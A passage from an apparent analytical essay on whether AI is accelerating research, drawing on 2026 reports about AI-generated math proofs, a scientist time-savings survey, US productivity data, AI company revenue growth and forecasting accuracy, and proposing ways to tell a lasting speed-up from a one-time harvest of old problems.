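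In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for the October results. He has no doubt that some would follow if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 solutions, though he notes that AI might take over the work of understanding them too. There is already some evidence that the proofs build on one another. Four other papers from the same release cite OpenAI's new result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Another paper, on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two more of the new results. So far, however, the results have mostly been used in the model's own proofs.

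The proofs also reuse human ideas in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says his favourite trick, borrowed from one branch of mathematics for use in another, appears in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". This resembles the combinatorial model of growth, except that AI can try far more of the possible pairs of ideas than people can. AI could produce an enormous number of results this way from ideas people already had, but the results would stop once those ideas and problems were used up, unless the proofs also introduced new methods.

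AI may also slow down some of the work that human mathematicians do. In *Open problems, open mathematics*, Auffinger (2026) reports that some colleagues no longer plan to post their papers before publication, and that trainees are rushing out work because they fear someone else will quickly carry out their strategies. If people share fewer half-finished ideas, the loss would take years to show up in a count of solved problems.

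### Hours saved and hypotheses waiting

Outside mathematics and software, most of the evidence comes from scientists' own estimates. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Nearly half used it every day.

If someone with a 45-hour week puts all seven hours back into the same work, she gets about 18% more done:

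$$\frac{45}{45-7} \approx 1.18.$$

This would be a valuable gain, but far smaller than the tenfold speed-up that some forecasts describe. The figure may be too high if scientists overestimate the time they save, as the programmers did, or too low if AI lets them attempt work they would otherwise never have started, since that doesn't count as saved time.

The survey's most informative result is that about 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing.

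### Productivity, revenue and forecasts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years. It was somewhat above the roughly 1.5% typical of the 2010s and well below the nearly 3% of the computer boom.

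One year of 2.1% growth is compatible with almost any view about AI. Growth varies from year to year by more than half a percentage point for reasons unrelated to technology, and a proof or an untested drug candidate adds nothing to output until someone uses it. AI is also a small part of the economy. By the writer Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July, about 0.3% of American output, and some of that revenue came from other countries. As with early computers, a technology that makes up so little of the economy could be improving extremely fast without changing total output much.

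AI revenue seems to be accelerating. This could be partly a small-scale case of Hanson's sum of exponentials, in which a total accelerates because its parts grow at different steady rates. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold yearly pace in early 2026. Over that period OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Suppose one company starts with 90% of the market and grows 3.5-fold every year, while the other grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

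Forecasters have nevertheless mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on past questions, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected the two companies to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that level in July. Todd himself, more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on the difficult FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

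That is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI will soon stop improving. It is weaker evidence about economic growth, because these forecasts concerned benchmarks and revenue. The errors also share a cause, so they are closer to one large surprise than to dozens of separate ones. A few people expected too much. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, whom METR quotes as an extreme case, predicted in August that AI would have solved about 99% of mathematics' current questions by the end of 2026. That looks very unlikely, since only 32 of djbinder's top 100 were resolved in six months.

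### Telling a lasting speed-up from a harvest

Many of the recent discoveries come from a backlog that had built up over a long time. Programs contain a limited number of old flaws, and mathematicians had spent centuries collecting problems they couldn't solve. At the pace of the last six months, djbinder's list of 100 would run out in about a year.

Suppose a field has 1,000 old problems within AI's reach, and people pose another 20 like them each year. If AI solves half of the outstanding problems every year, it solves 510 in the first year, 265 in the second, 143 in the third and about 21 in the tenth. The first few years look like a large acceleration, but the long-run pace depends entirely on how fast new problems appear. If AI also helps people find good new problems, or finds them itself, the pace could stay high or keep rising.

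The most useful data would therefore come from new problems, since old lists run out as their problems are solved. Each January, a panel could choose several hundred questions posed during the previous year and record how many were solved within the next 12 months. The panel would also have to keep its standard fixed and count how many worthwhile questions the field was producing, because solving a larger share of fewer questions wouldn't necessarily mean faster progress.

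To measure whether AI proofs have improved understanding, researchers could track how often later work uses their methods, especially work in other fields by people who had no part in the original result. Steady use five years later would suggest that the proofs had contributed useful methods as well as results, while a burst of citations in the first year would be little evidence of this.

Data on technology costs could help test whether faster discovery reaches the physical world. METR points to a Santa Fe Institute database that tracks the costs of 66 technologies up to 2013, before modern AI could have affected them. Researchers could choose a broad sample now, extend each series to 2025, and check whether most costs fall faster than their earlier trends. Choosing the sample in advance matters because a few spectacular successes will be easy to find afterwards. In laboratory science,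 a shrinking backlog of hypotheses would be encouraging only if the number of completed experiments was rising, since the backlog also shrinks when people propose fewer hypotheses.

For AI research itself, METR could repeat its assessment at several companies, with fewer redactions, and separate the effect of growth in computing power from that of better methods. If the doubled pace came mostly from reinforcement learning, it should fade as the easy gains run out. If it came from AI doing more of the research, it should last through several generations of models, including periods when spending on computing power grows more slowly.

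Productivity growth will probably be the last evidence to show whether AI has sped up research. Even ten years of 3% growth wouldn't establish a permanent change, because the computer boom lasted about that long before growth fell back. Growth of 5% or more, sustained for several years across many industries, would be much harder to explain as another computer boom.
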